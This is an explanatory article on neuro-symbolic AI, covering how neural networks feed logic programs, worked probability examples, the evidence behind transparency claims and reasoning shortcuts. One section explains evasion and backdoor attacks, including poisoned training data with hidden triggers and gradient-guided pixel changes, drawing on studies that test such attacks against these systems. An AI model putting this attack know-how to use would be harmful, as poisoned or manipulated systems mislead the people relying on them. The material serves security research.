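# Is neuro-symbolic AI transparent and robust by design?

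## How neural networks and symbolic rules are combined

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, so that both take part in learning or in producing the answer. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set by training on examples. A symbolic program is a set of facts and rules that people can write and read, such as "if the light is red, stop". Usually the network turns an image, a sound or a text into named concepts ("red light", "digit 3"), and the rules turn those concepts into an output. Advocates describe such systems as more transparent and trustworthy than a network alone, and many add that they are robust by design. How far either claim can hold depends on how the two parts are combined, which varies widely between designs.

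### What each part does well and badly

An ordinary program is hard to beat on tasks with an exact definition, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a graph. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, does well on tasks such as spotting a dog in a photograph, for which nobody can write down comparable steps. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) uses this contrast to motivate a programming language for neuro-symbolic systems. A logic program is readable but accepts only structured input, whereas a neural network can process raw pixels but gives no readable account of its answer. In the paper's small example, a network can read the five symbols in an image of the handwritten formula 1 + 3 / 5, and a conventional algorithm then computes the result, 1.6.

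Neural networks and symbolic rules each have weaknesses that the other might cover. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list three weaknesses of the symbolic side. Experts can almost never write down everything relevant, few statements about the world hold without exception, and pure logic copes badly with the volume of data from cameras and microphones. Neural networks, they argue, need a lot of data, do not easily take in expert knowledge, work as black boxes, and do worse when conditions drift away from the training data. They can also give probability to outputs that break a known rule. Belle and Marcus advocate combining the two, and their complaint about data is somewhat weaker where data are plentiful. Their point about broken rules is harder to dismiss, since nothing in an ordinary network's output layer prevents such outputs.

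An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates the possible gain. They trained two systems to play a simplified PacMan maze from images of the screen. The purely neural system succeeded in 84.9% of test games after 50,000 training games, while the neuro-symbolic one reached 99.4% after 50. However, the programmers had given the second system the rules for finding a path free of enemies, so its network only had to identify what was in each cell of a five-by-five grid. The results show how much good hand-written rules can help when they fit the task exactly, but most real tasks do not come with such rules.

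### From the 1990s to the current definitions

In the 1990s, researchers were already holding workshops on combining neural networks with symbolic rules. In 1994, Towell and Shavlik's system KBANN inserted if-then rules into a neural network and extracted rules from it after training. In 1999, d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha combined logic programming with backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks.

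d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, turned two decades of this work into a programme and called it the third wave of AI, after a first wave built on logic and a second built on neural networks. They began from the usual complaints about deep learning: it is brittle under deliberate attack, hard to explain, and hungry for data and energy. One of their arguments for symbols is very simple. Suppose someone finds out that a complicated network serves to add two handwritten digits. They would then surely prefer the addition itself to be exact and to work for numbers of any size, which a symbolic "+" achieves at once.

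In *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, De Smet and De Raedt (2025) complained of an "alphabet soup" of named systems and proposed a formal definition of neuro-symbolic AI built on two functions. A logic function picks out the situations that satisfy a formula, and a belief function, usually a neural network, gives each situation a weight. Neuro-symbolic inference multiplies the two and adds up the results over all situations. De Smet and De Raedt fitted 26 existing systems into this definition.

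*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) defines the field much more broadly. It places systems on four scales (reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning) and accepts any computer program as the symbolic part, so a language model that runs Python code also counts. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. The question matters because a security result for a network attached to fixed rules may not hold for a chatbot with a calculator.

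### Four ways of joining them

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish between encouraging a model to comply with a rule and enforcing the rule. Some of the four main designs encourage compliance and others enforce it, so the main question for each is whether its rules still constrain the system when it is used after training.

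The mildest design penalizes the network during training for breaking the rules. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and a designer can add a term to it that grows when the outputs break a rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) derives such a term from probability. For example, a network might give three labels the separate probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, under the rule that exactly one label is correct. If each label were drawn independently, the chance of drawing exactly one would be 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.582. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that chance, here about 0.54, and it shrinks towards zero as one label's probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so the network can also train on unlabelled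 images. When only some of the images had labels, the method came close to the best results of its time on three standard image collections.

Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, introduced, reach a similar end through fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A network supplies the degree to which, for example, a loan application counts as approved. A rule that begins "for all applications" then needs some way to average. A recent use of the method on business processes, *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), gives the usual formula for the truth of such a rule over n cases with truth values u₁ to uₙ:

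truth = 1 − [ (1/n) · Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ ]^(1/p)

A higher p makes the measure stricter by giving more weight to cases where the rule holds less well. If a rule holds fully in two cases and to degree 0.4 in a third, its overall truth is 0.80 with p = 1 and about 0.65 with p = 2. Training pushes the overall truth upwards. *NeuPSL* (2022) describes this as optimisation under logical constraints "relaxed into a loss function", and the longer paper *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) likewise treats a required level of truth as a soft constraint.

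With either method, the rules constrain the network only during training. The penalty plays no part in later computations, so the network alone determines the output. Even during training, the penalty is weighed against the other terms in the loss, and the network may end up violating a rule slightly in exchange for a better fit to the data. Belle and Marcus warn that knowledge placed in a loss function "may not be obeyed after training".

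A stricter design builds the rules into the network's structure. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a network's last layer with one that gives probability only to outputs that satisfy the rules. If everything labelled "dog" must also be labelled "animal", the combination "dog, not animal" gets probability zero. This holds for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. In tests on hierarchical labelling, pathfinding and preference learning, Ahmed and colleagues report that all outputs satisfied the rules. An output can satisfy the rules and still be wrong, such as "cat, animal" for a picture of a dog. The older technique of using rules to set a network's starting weights only partly fits this design, since later training can change those weights.

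In the design most relevant to the security evidence, the network's predictions become facts in a logic program, which computes the answer. DeepProbLog and Scallop both work this way. Every answer passes through the program, so the program enforces its rules whenever the system is in use, but it applies them to whatever concepts the network supplies. If the network reads a 3 as a 5 in an addition problem, the program does the arithmetic correctly but adds 5 instead of 3.

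Finally, a language model can write formulas for a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical or mathematical constraints. Belle and Marcus describe Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question from ordinary language into logic and a symbolic engine computes the answer. The solver's answer must satisfy the formulas it receives, but the language model generates those formulas anew each time from its own interpretation of the question. If the translation drops a condition, the solver may return a correct solution to a different problem. Chiatti and colleagues make the same point about tool use in general, noting that reliability also depends on which tool the model picks and how it combines the results, and that both steps are often brittle.

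### From an image to an answer

Two pieces of work supply much of the experimental evidence on attacks, and both study networks that feed a logic program. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, tested DeepProbLog, and Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, tested Scallop. In both frameworks the computation follows the same chain:

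x → p(z | x) → K → y

Here x is the input, such as an image. The network computes p(z | x), the probability of each possible concept z given that input. K is the symbolic program, and y is the output. Several concepts may lead to the same output, so the probability of an output is a sum:

P(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), taken over all concepts z from which K derives y

This is the simplest form of De Smet and De Raedt's definition. The program acts as the logic function, which keeps or discards each z, and the network supplies the belief.

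Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built their framework on an existing language, ProbLog, in which facts carry probabilities. A ProbLog program can state that a burglary happens with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, add the rule that either one sets off the alarm, and compute how likely the alarm is. DeepProbLog adds the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. Their standard illustration is adding two images of handwritten digits, for which the program needs one rule:

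addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z equals A + B. The "digit" predicate is the only part of the rule that uses a neural network.

To answer a query, DeepProbLog first collects every instance of the rules relevant to the query and runs the neural network on each image those instances refer to. It then rewrites the instances as one logical formula and compiles the formula into a diagram that is quick to evaluate. Finally, it evaluates the diagram from the bottom up, multiplying probabilities for each "and" and adding them for each "or".

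A small case can be done by hand. Suppose the network gives the first image probability 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second image 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being a 2. The program treats the two readings as independent, so the probability of each pair is a product:

| First image | Second image | Probability of the pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 7 |
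| 3 | 2 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 7 |

Two pairs add up to 7, so its probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The sum 9 has probability 0.18, and the sum 5 has probability 0.08. Every other sum, such as 8, has probability 0, however confident the network is, because no available pair of digits adds up to it.

### How sums teach the network to read digits

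In this set-up, the digit classifier learns only from pairs of images labelled with their sum. The individual images have no digit labels.

It can do so because the probability of the correct sum depends smoothly on the network's outputs. Say the label on the pair above is 7. Write a₃ and a₅ for the probabilities that the network gives to 3 and 5 on the first image, and b₄ and b₂ for those it gives to 4 and 2 on the second. Then:

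P(7) = a₃ · b₄ + a₅ · b₂

A gradient measures how much a result changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. The gradient of P(7) with respect to a₃ is b₄, or 0.9, and with respect to a₅ it is b₂, or 0.1. Raising the probability assigned to a 3 therefore increases the probability of the correct sum nine times as fast as raising the probability assigned to a 5. Training uses backpropagation to pass these gradients back through the network and adjust its parameters.

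Of the 0.74 probability of a sum of 7, 0.72 comes from the pair 3 and 4. Given the label 7, the first image is therefore a 3 with probability 0.72 / 0.74, or about 0.97. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of P(7), the network receives exactly the correction it would get if the first image were labelled "97% a 3, 3% a 5". If the label had been 9, the only pair left would be 5 and 4, and the correction would push the network hard towards reading the first image as a 5. Over thousands of pairs in which the same digits appear in different sums, these corrections teach the network to classify the images by digit.

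The logic engine does not have to be differentiable, and Marra and colleagues list the belief that it does among the common misconceptions about the field. The network only needs some method that provides a learning signal for its outputs. In abductive learning, one alternative they describe, the logic engine infers which symbolic facts would fit the observations, and the network is then trained on those facts as if they were labels.

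Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a conventional image network that classified each pair of digit images directly as one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and ended up more accurate. After a small change to the program, a model trained on single digits could also add three-digit numbers, though somewhat less accurately because errors on individual digits accumulate. The conventional network could not handle inputs of varying length. The extended paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), attributes the difference to background knowledge, since a standard classifier can learn the sums but has no way to include the definition of addition.

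A network trained on outputs alone does not need labelled concepts, but the concepts it learns are less certain to have their intended meanings. In some tasks, it can produce the right outputs from the wrong concepts, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

Exact calculation also takes much more computation as the number of digits increases, since two digits allow 100 combinations and five allow 100,000. Compiling the formula into a diagram avoids a lot of repeated work, but Marra and colleagues note that the diagram can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

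Scallop gives up some exactness for speed. For each possible answer it keeps only the k most probable proofs, where a proof is one way of deriving the answer from the facts. With k = 1, the answer 7 in the example keeps the pair 3 and 4 and loses the pair 5 and 2, so its score is 0.72 instead of 0.74. The training signal also changes, because no gradient flows to the reading "5". Li and colleagues made k = 1 the default for learning and report that it works best in many applications. One of Scallop's cruder scoring methods takes the smallest number wherever the logic has an "and" and the largest wherever it has an "or". It would give 7 a score of 0.8, which is quick to compute but is not a true probability. Richards and colleagues class DeepProbLog as covering all potential solutions and Scallop as covering some of them, and they put methods that draw samples in another group.

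### The vocabulary of attacks

In both frameworks, the network and the program connect at a single interface, where the network's probabilities become facts that the rules can use. Manhaeve and colleagues describe each side as a black box to the other. The program receives, for example, "3, with probability 0.8", but has no access to the image. Someone who can alter only the image can therefore influence the program only by changing the network's predictions about the concepts. Corallo and colleagues base their experiments on this limit. Their attacker can tamper with images and with the labels on the final outputs, but not with the program or any other facts it receives.

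Security researchers first sort attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens at run time, the attacker makes a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error, without altering the trained system. In their tests on handwritten digits, Richards and colleagues use a common definition of "small", under which no pixel's brightness may change by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then run a 100-step search for the most damaging change within that limit.

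A backdoor attack comes earlier, when the attacker poisons part of the training data so that the system learns to react to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in a fixed position in the image. The trained system behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so a routine accuracy test will not reveal the problem. When the trigger appears, the system produces the output the attacker wants. In Corallo and colleagues' experiments, the attacker usually controls 10% of the training examples and changes both the image and its label, which is called dirty-label poisoning. A targeted attack steers every input containing the trigger to one chosen output, while an untargeted attack succeeds whenever the trigger turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

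Attackers also differ in what they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters and, in the evasion tests of Richards and colleagues, the symbolic program. A black-box attacker lacks this access, like the malicious data supplier in the work of Corallo and colleagues, who knows neither the network's architecture nor its parameters. White-box access is especially useful against systems like DeepProbLog and Scallop, which correct the digit classifier by passing gradients back from the sum. An attacker can follow those gradients further back, to the individual pixels, to find which ones to change to make the sum wrong.

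The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate, but the two teams define it differently. Richards and colleagues use the share of accuracy lost, which is the drop in accuracy under attack divided by accuracy before the attack. For targeted attacks, Corallo and colleagues use the share of inputs that the trigger makes the system classify as the attacker's target. They count only inputs that the system classifies correctly without the trigger and whose right answer is not already the target.

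The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 test images right, and the attacker's target is not the true answer for any of those 900. With the trigger in place, the system gets only 540 right, all of them among the original 900. Of the 360 new errors, 90 land on the target. The attack success rate is (0.90 − 0.54) / 0.90, or 40%, when measured as lost accuracy, but 90 / 900, or 10%, when measured as redirected inputs. For untargeted attacks, Corallo and colleagues count every correct answer that turns wrong, which again gives 40% here. That figure can still differ from lost accuracy, because a trigger sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one by accident, and the accuracy measure subtracts those cases from the damage.

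## What transparency means here, and the evidence for it

When DeepProbLog adds two handwritten digits, a person can inspect the digits it recognised and the rule that added them, which is not possible with a conventional network that maps the two images straight to "7". Advocates base the claim of transparency on this difference. However, transparency covers several properties, and a system can have some without the others.

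### Four properties called transparency

A system has readable rules if a person can read its symbolic program and work out what it would do with any given concepts. It has inspectable concepts if a person can see the intermediate predictions for a particular input, such as "3, with probability 0.8". It provides a trace if it records which concepts and rules produced a particular output. It provides a useful explanation if what it shows helps someone judge whether the output is right, or correct it when it is wrong.

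A programmer can examine the software to check whether it has readable rules, inspectable concepts and a trace. Their usefulness also depends on the user and the task, so it has to be tested with people.

*Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel--Delétie and Sarker, 2025) defines interpretability broadly, as the extent to which users can understand a system's operations, and notes that researchers have little consensus on a more precise definition. It classifies explanations as global or local, and as ante-hoc or post-hoc. A global explanation describes how the whole model behaves, as readable rules do, while a local explanation covers one decision, as a trace does. An ante-hoc explanation comes from the structure of the system itself, while a post-hoc explanation comes from an additional method and may not match the real reasons for the output.

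Agiollo and Omicini (2023), in *Measuring Trustworthiness in Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, define transparency as the gain that a neuro-symbolic system offers over its purely neural components. This comparative standard is sensible because a system can be easier to understand than the network inside it and still be hard to understand.

### What each design provides

The four ways of joining networks and rules differ a lot in what they let a person see.

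| Design | Readable rules | Inspectable concepts | Trace from concepts to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as a training penalty | Yes, but not in use after training | Only if the network outputs them | No |
| Rules built into the network's structure | Yes | Only if the network outputs them | Partial: shows which outputs the rules exclude |
| Network feeding a logic program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model writing formulas for a solver | Yes, but new ones for each question | Yes, as symbols in the formulas | From the formulas to the answer |

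Usefulness has no column because none of the designs guarantees it.

A training penalty provides the least transparency. Suppose a bank trains a network with a penalty for breaking the rule "refuse any applicant with no income", and the network later refuses an applicant with no income. The decision fits the rule, but the network did not use the rule to make it, and may have based the decision on the applicant's postcode. Quoting the rule to the applicant would be a post-hoc justification. Marra and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the symbolic part explicit, since people can then inspect how the predicted symbols contributed to each output.

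Rules in the network's structure apply to every output but explain only part of it. For example, the earlier rule about dogs and animals explains why the system never answers "dog, not animal", but not why it answered "dog" rather than "cat".

When a system pairs a language model with a solver, a person can read the formulas and check that the answer satisfies them, but still has to compare the formulas with the original question. A language model can also describe its reasoning in ordinary sentences. Mättas, Järv and Tammet (2026), in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count such descriptions as symbolic explanations only if they have a formal structure that a program can execute or check. Their reason is that a description can sound right without reflecting the computation that produced the answer.

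### The argument for transparency

For a network that feeds a logic program, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The concepts have names that people understand.
2. The rules are explicit.
3. The output follows from the concepts and the rules.
4. Therefore the concepts and the rules explain the output.

*A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the very strong claim that symbolic representations turn the black box into a "glass box", with a log from which auditors can reconstruct exactly which rules contributed to an outcome. It contrasts this with LIME and SHAP, two popular post-hoc methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simpler model around it. The simpler model may misrepresent how the original one works, whereas the trace of a logic program records the computation itself.

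That advantage makes the third premise true of systems like DeepProbLog and Scallop. Marra and colleagues are more cautious about the conclusion. They call neuro-symbolic models "typically" interpretable by design on two conditions, either of which can fail: the symbolic reasoning must have limited complexity, and the symbols must mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.

The first premise is weaker than it seems, because the programmer chose the concept names, and a name gives no information about how the network detects the concept. If a driving system brakes because it reports "red light, probability 0.97", the trace goes back only as far as that number. It doesn't show whether the network responded to the traffic light or to the tail lamp of a parked van. Marra and colleagues accept that the explanation, though faithful to the symbolic computation, doesn't show how the network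 produced its symbols. In some tasks the network attaches a name to the wrong thing, and the trace then misleads anyone who assumes the name is correct.

*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) argues that interactions between the neural and symbolic parts can make the whole system harder to understand than a network alone, but that dividing the work also leaves the network with a smaller, more focused task. The paper therefore proposes building explanations backward from the decision. For example, suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and its network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian". The red light is enough to justify stopping, so the explanation can leave out the pedestrian detector. The next step is to find which parts of the image were enough to make the network output "red light". This is a narrower question than why the car stopped, but answering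 it still means explaining a neural network.

The second premise is that the rules are explicit, but people may still be unable to follow them in practice, because even simple rules can produce very long traces. In single-digit addition, eight pairs of digits add up to 7. With two three-digit numbers, 1,000 pairs add up to 999, and an exact calculation includes all of them. A person could read only the most probable pair, much as Scallop does when it keeps a single proof. This loses little when the network assigns a high probability to one value for each digit. When several digits are uncertain, the most probable pair may account for only a small part of the probability, so a short explanation leaves out most of the calculation.

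Readers also need some skill to understand formulas. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses logical combinations of concepts to describe what individual neurons in a network respond to. Its user study recruited 100 people through the online platform Prolific, all from a group with proven skills in AI evaluation tasks. According to the paper, the complexity of the formulas and the need to understand the model's task limit who can take part in such a study. The paper explains ordinary networks rather than neuro-symbolic ones, but readers face the same difficulty with logic in both.

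*Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of explainability in the field, gives a similar reason for caution. A system's logic may be readable, but an explanation that suits a specialist may need a further step before other users can understand it. That step could reintroduce the gap between explanation and computation, since a simplified account can omit or distort part of the trace. Designers can also limit the size of the symbolic part from the start. Michel--Delétie and Sarker describe one method that shortens a system's decision policies until people can interpret them.

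Even when all three premises hold, the conclusion establishes only why the output follows from the concepts, and gives no independent reason to believe the output is right. When the network misreads a digit, the trace still shows a correct addition, and an attacker who causes the misreading also corrupts the explanation. The advocates' best reply starts from the fact that a person who can see the image may spot the mistake at once.

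### Correcting a concept or a rule

Advocates can point out that a person can act on the trace. In the earlier addition example, the system's best answer was 7, mainly because the network read the images as a 3 and a 4. If a person says the first image is a 5, the program sets the probability of that reading to 1 and recalculates the sum. The answer 9 now has probability 0.9, which is the network's probability that the second image is a 4, and 7 has probability 0.1. The correction requires no retraining, and the person can predict its effect from the rule. A conventional network that maps image pairs directly to sums has no digit prediction to correct.

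Editing a rule works in much the same way. If a programmer replaces "A + B" with "A × B" in the digit program, the program can multiply using the same digit classifier. Guo and colleagues call this kind of change "surgical" and contrast it with retraining a network, which costs more and can damage abilities the network already had. They cite CREST, a system in which changing the underlying graph of facts updates the decision logic, so a new regulation could take effect immediately.

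These are strong reasons to prefer an explicit program, though they apply more to some designs than others. If the rules are only a training penalty, changing one has no effect until somebody retrains the network. Correcting a concept fixes one case but doesn't change the network, which may make the same mistake on the next image. Marra and colleagues suggest using the corrections for further training, which could reduce repeated errors but brings back some of the work and uncertainty of retraining. Correction also requires somebody who can recognise the mistake, which is easy with a handwritten digit but may be hard with a medical scan. Having a person check every concept on every input also loses much of the benefit of automation.

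Some research has tested correction on a harder problem, in which a model gets the right answers by relying on an accidental cue. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) compared a neuro-symbolic model with a conventional image network. It explained the conventional network using Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that mattered most. A heat map can show that a network relied on a particular cube, but not whether the cube's colour, size or shape mattered. A symbolic explanation can name the colour, and a person can then reply that colour should not count. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, work of this kind has shown that explanations of the raw input may not be enough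 to remove such behaviour, and that richer symbolic explanations can solve the problem.

However, the experiment in *Right for the Right Concept* favoured the neuro-symbolic model in two ways. It assumed that the part of the model that recognises concepts was nearly perfect and corrected only the reasoning built on those concepts. It also used simulated user feedback. The experiment can therefore show that a model learns from correct feedback at the symbolic level, but not that people would notice the accidental cue or give the right correction.

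Agiollo and Omicini propose two ways to measure this kind of control. When designers insert knowledge into a network, researchers could measure how much of it the network absorbs. When a method extracts rules from a network, a person could refine the rules and feed them back, and researchers could measure what share remains after the whole cycle. Agiollo and Omicini present both as missing metrics, so in 2023 researchers had no accepted way to measure how much control the symbolic part gives.

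### How often researchers test the claim

From more than 10,000 papers presented at leading AI conferences in 2021 and 2022, Michel--Delétie and Sarker selected 54 that used neuro-symbolic methods and made trustworthiness a central aim. All but two of the 54 concerned interpretability, but Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite only five that included user studies. Those five covered subjects as different as medical diagnosis, fake news and completing a graph of known facts, and the field has no standard design for such studies that would make their results comparable.

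The review also suggests that a system's being neuro-symbolic does not ensure that its explanations are faithful. Michel--Delétie and Sarker set aside 16 papers on learning rules and classed 24 of the remaining interpretability papers as ante-hoc, 8 as post-hoc and 2 as ambiguous. They question whether the post-hoc methods contribute to trustworthiness at all, because such explanations can hide faults in the decision process. They also found that papers do not often assess whether explanations match the actual decision, and conclude that "NeSy systems are not always interpretable". The share of papers with user studies, one in ten, may be lower across the wider field, because they excluded the many papers that mentioned interpretability only briefly, as a welcome by-product.

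Explainable AI in general has the same problem. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched for papers containing keywords related to explainability and found 18,254. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, reported some form of human study. Suh and colleagues searched much more broadly than Michel--Delétie and Sarker, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, though they may make neuro-symbolic researchers look better.

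The survey by Mättas and colleagues covers work from 2020 to mid-2026 and labels the evidence in each paper. "Measured" means that the paper reports an experiment supporting the claim, "claimed" that it asserts the benefit without testing or proving it, and "formal" that it gives a proof under stated assumptions. A paper can receive several labels. Adding up the labels in the survey's tables gives the following picture:

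| Type of benefit | Measured | Formal | Claimed | Not evaluated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 127 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 140 |
| Understandability | 41 | 6 | 29 | 7 | 83 |

About 91% of the labels for performance are "measured", against 49% for understandability, so researchers in this field run experiments much less often when the claim concerns understanding. "Measured" may also refer to an automatic test without human participants, such as how closely a set of extracted rules matches a network's outputs.

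Agiollo and Omicini help explain the gap. They found metrics for computable properties of explanations, such as length, coverage and correctness, but "basically no metrics" for what people gain from them. Existing metrics also score each explanation in isolation, but Agiollo and Omicini define transparency by comparing the combined system with its neural part. They add that a measure should include the effort of obtaining an explanation, because an excellent set of rules may take a lot of computation to extract. They still describe most neuro-symbolic systems as more transparent "by design", although they say nobody yet has a proper way to measure this gain.

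Guo and colleagues go further and assume the conclusion in their definition of auditing, "the architectural capacity for transparency and interpretability". They include a study only if it proposes or evaluates a neuro-symbolic design for verification, traceability or correction. These studies can illustrate what the designs allow, but they cannot show that auditors find more errors with these designs than with other tools, because the collection leaves out the other tools.

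Another substitute for testing explanations with people is to have a language model rate them. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a neuro-symbolic system for clinical explanations, reports scores for "human-aligned" usefulness and sensemaking that came from a language model rating, for example, whether an explanation would help users act on a prediction. For a related score, narrative coherence, the team used a formula based on text length and keywords whenever it could not read a number from the model's reply. Such scores can help developers compare drafts cheaply, but they are weak evidence that clinicians understand the system better.

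### Studies with people

Very few user studies appear to directly compare explanations from neuro-symbolic systems with those from neural ones. The closest substitute is research on concept bottleneck models, which are neural networks that first predict a small set of named concepts and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. Like neuro-symbolic systems, they use concepts that people can inspect, but their final step is usually learned from data instead of following explicit rules, so this research provides little evidence about whether readable rules help.

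*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports separate studies with experts and lay people, who could change the concepts a model had predicted. About half of the experts' changes corrected errors, and the other half were adjustments made to see how the model would react. The experts made fewer changes as the study went on, and the paper suggests that they needed to experiment less once they had a working idea of how the model behaved. Lay participants who used an accurate model also mostly made adjustments, while those with an inaccurate model intervened more. People therefore used the concepts partly to learn about the model, but this took repeated probing, which the paper considers impractical for some users and applications.

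*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reviews earlier user studies of concept explanations. People generally found the explanations informative and easy to interpret, and in some studies the explanations helped them predict what a model would do. There was also some evidence that lay users and models performed better together when the users could change the concepts, especially when the model was not very accurate.

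But the review identifies important gaps in the design of these studies. Some had no group of people working without AI, so nobody can tell whether the AI helped. One study also lacked a group that saw only the model's answer and a group that saw the concepts but could not change them, so any improvement could have come from the answer, the explanation or the chance to intervene. Testing the claim about neuro-symbolic systems would require one more group, which would get a standard explanation of an equally accurate neural network.

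Evidence on explanation formats gives little support to the idea that rules have a special advantage. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied people working with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses past trials to choose the next one. They received explanations as rules, pictures or text, and completed a standard questionnaire on trust. Trust rose significantly with every format, but scores for how understandable and predictable people found the system did not rise consistently. The system was not neuro-symbolic, and a questionnaire measures only what people think they understand. Still, the result suggests that trust is not a reliable sign of understanding.

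More trust isn't always desirable, either. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite research in which explanations helped novices but not necessarily experts, and in which people who received explanations decided faster but less accurately. They also warn that explanations of little practical use can increase acceptance and lead people to rely too much on AI.

*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) suggests that symbols could improve collaboration by giving people and machines a shared vocabulary, but it describes research on such systems as underexplored. It also cites an analysis of 370 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. Most proposals for transparent neuro-symbolic systems concern decisions, from medical diagnosis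 to credit, so there is no good reason to assume, without testing, that a readable trace will improve the result.

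## When correct answers rest on wrong concepts

A system that adds handwritten digits can misread a 3 and a 4 as a 2 and a 5 and still return the correct sum, 7. This can happen by luck on a single pair of images, but in a reasoning shortcut the errors cancel out on every training example. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a case where the network's concept probabilities, p(z | x), fit the training labels as well as any setting of its parameters could, but differ from the true concepts. Because the fit is already the best possible, better training on the same labels cannot remove the error.

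The simplest case uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose a network reads two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and a program computes the exclusive-or of the two readings. The training labels give only the final result. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| True bits | Bits the network outputs | Correct label | Program's answer |
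|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same result follows from algebra. Swapping 0 and 1 turns a bit a into 1 ⊕ a, and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so (1 ⊕ a) ⊕ (1 ⊕ b) = a ⊕ b. A network that swaps both bits therefore gets every label right even though all its concepts are wrong. The four rows cover all possible inputs, so more training examples would only repeat them. The swapped network has the same loss as a correct one, so the training signal doesn't favour either.

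Ordinary spurious correlations, such as the accidental cues behind Clever Hans behaviour, lie in the input, and examples in which the cue no longer predicts the answer can expose them. A reasoning shortcut arises at the interface and can persist even when the data set is complete and unbiased. It can occur without an attacker, but Corallo and colleagues point out that an attacker could in theory exploit one to corrupt a system's reasoning while its outputs still obey the rules. Richards and colleagues link a shortcut to greater vulnerability to attack in one of their tests, Pathfinder.

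### A pedestrian read as a red light

The standard example with real consequences is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Both concepts lead to the same action, so training a network only on "stop" and "go" does not require it to tell them apart. The network may output "red light" for either one and never output "pedestrian", and the car will still stop whenever it should.

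Marconato and colleagues then imagine moving the trained network into an ambulance, whose program has an extra rule allowing it to pass red lights in an emergency. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, state the condition explicitly: in an emergency with no pedestrian on the road, the vehicle may go. The outcome in each scene is as follows:

| Scene | Network's output | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct action in an emergency |
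|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | **go** | stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stop | **go** | stop |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian in the last two scenes, even though the new rule is correct and the program applies it correctly. No test of the original car's actions could have revealed the danger, because they were all correct.

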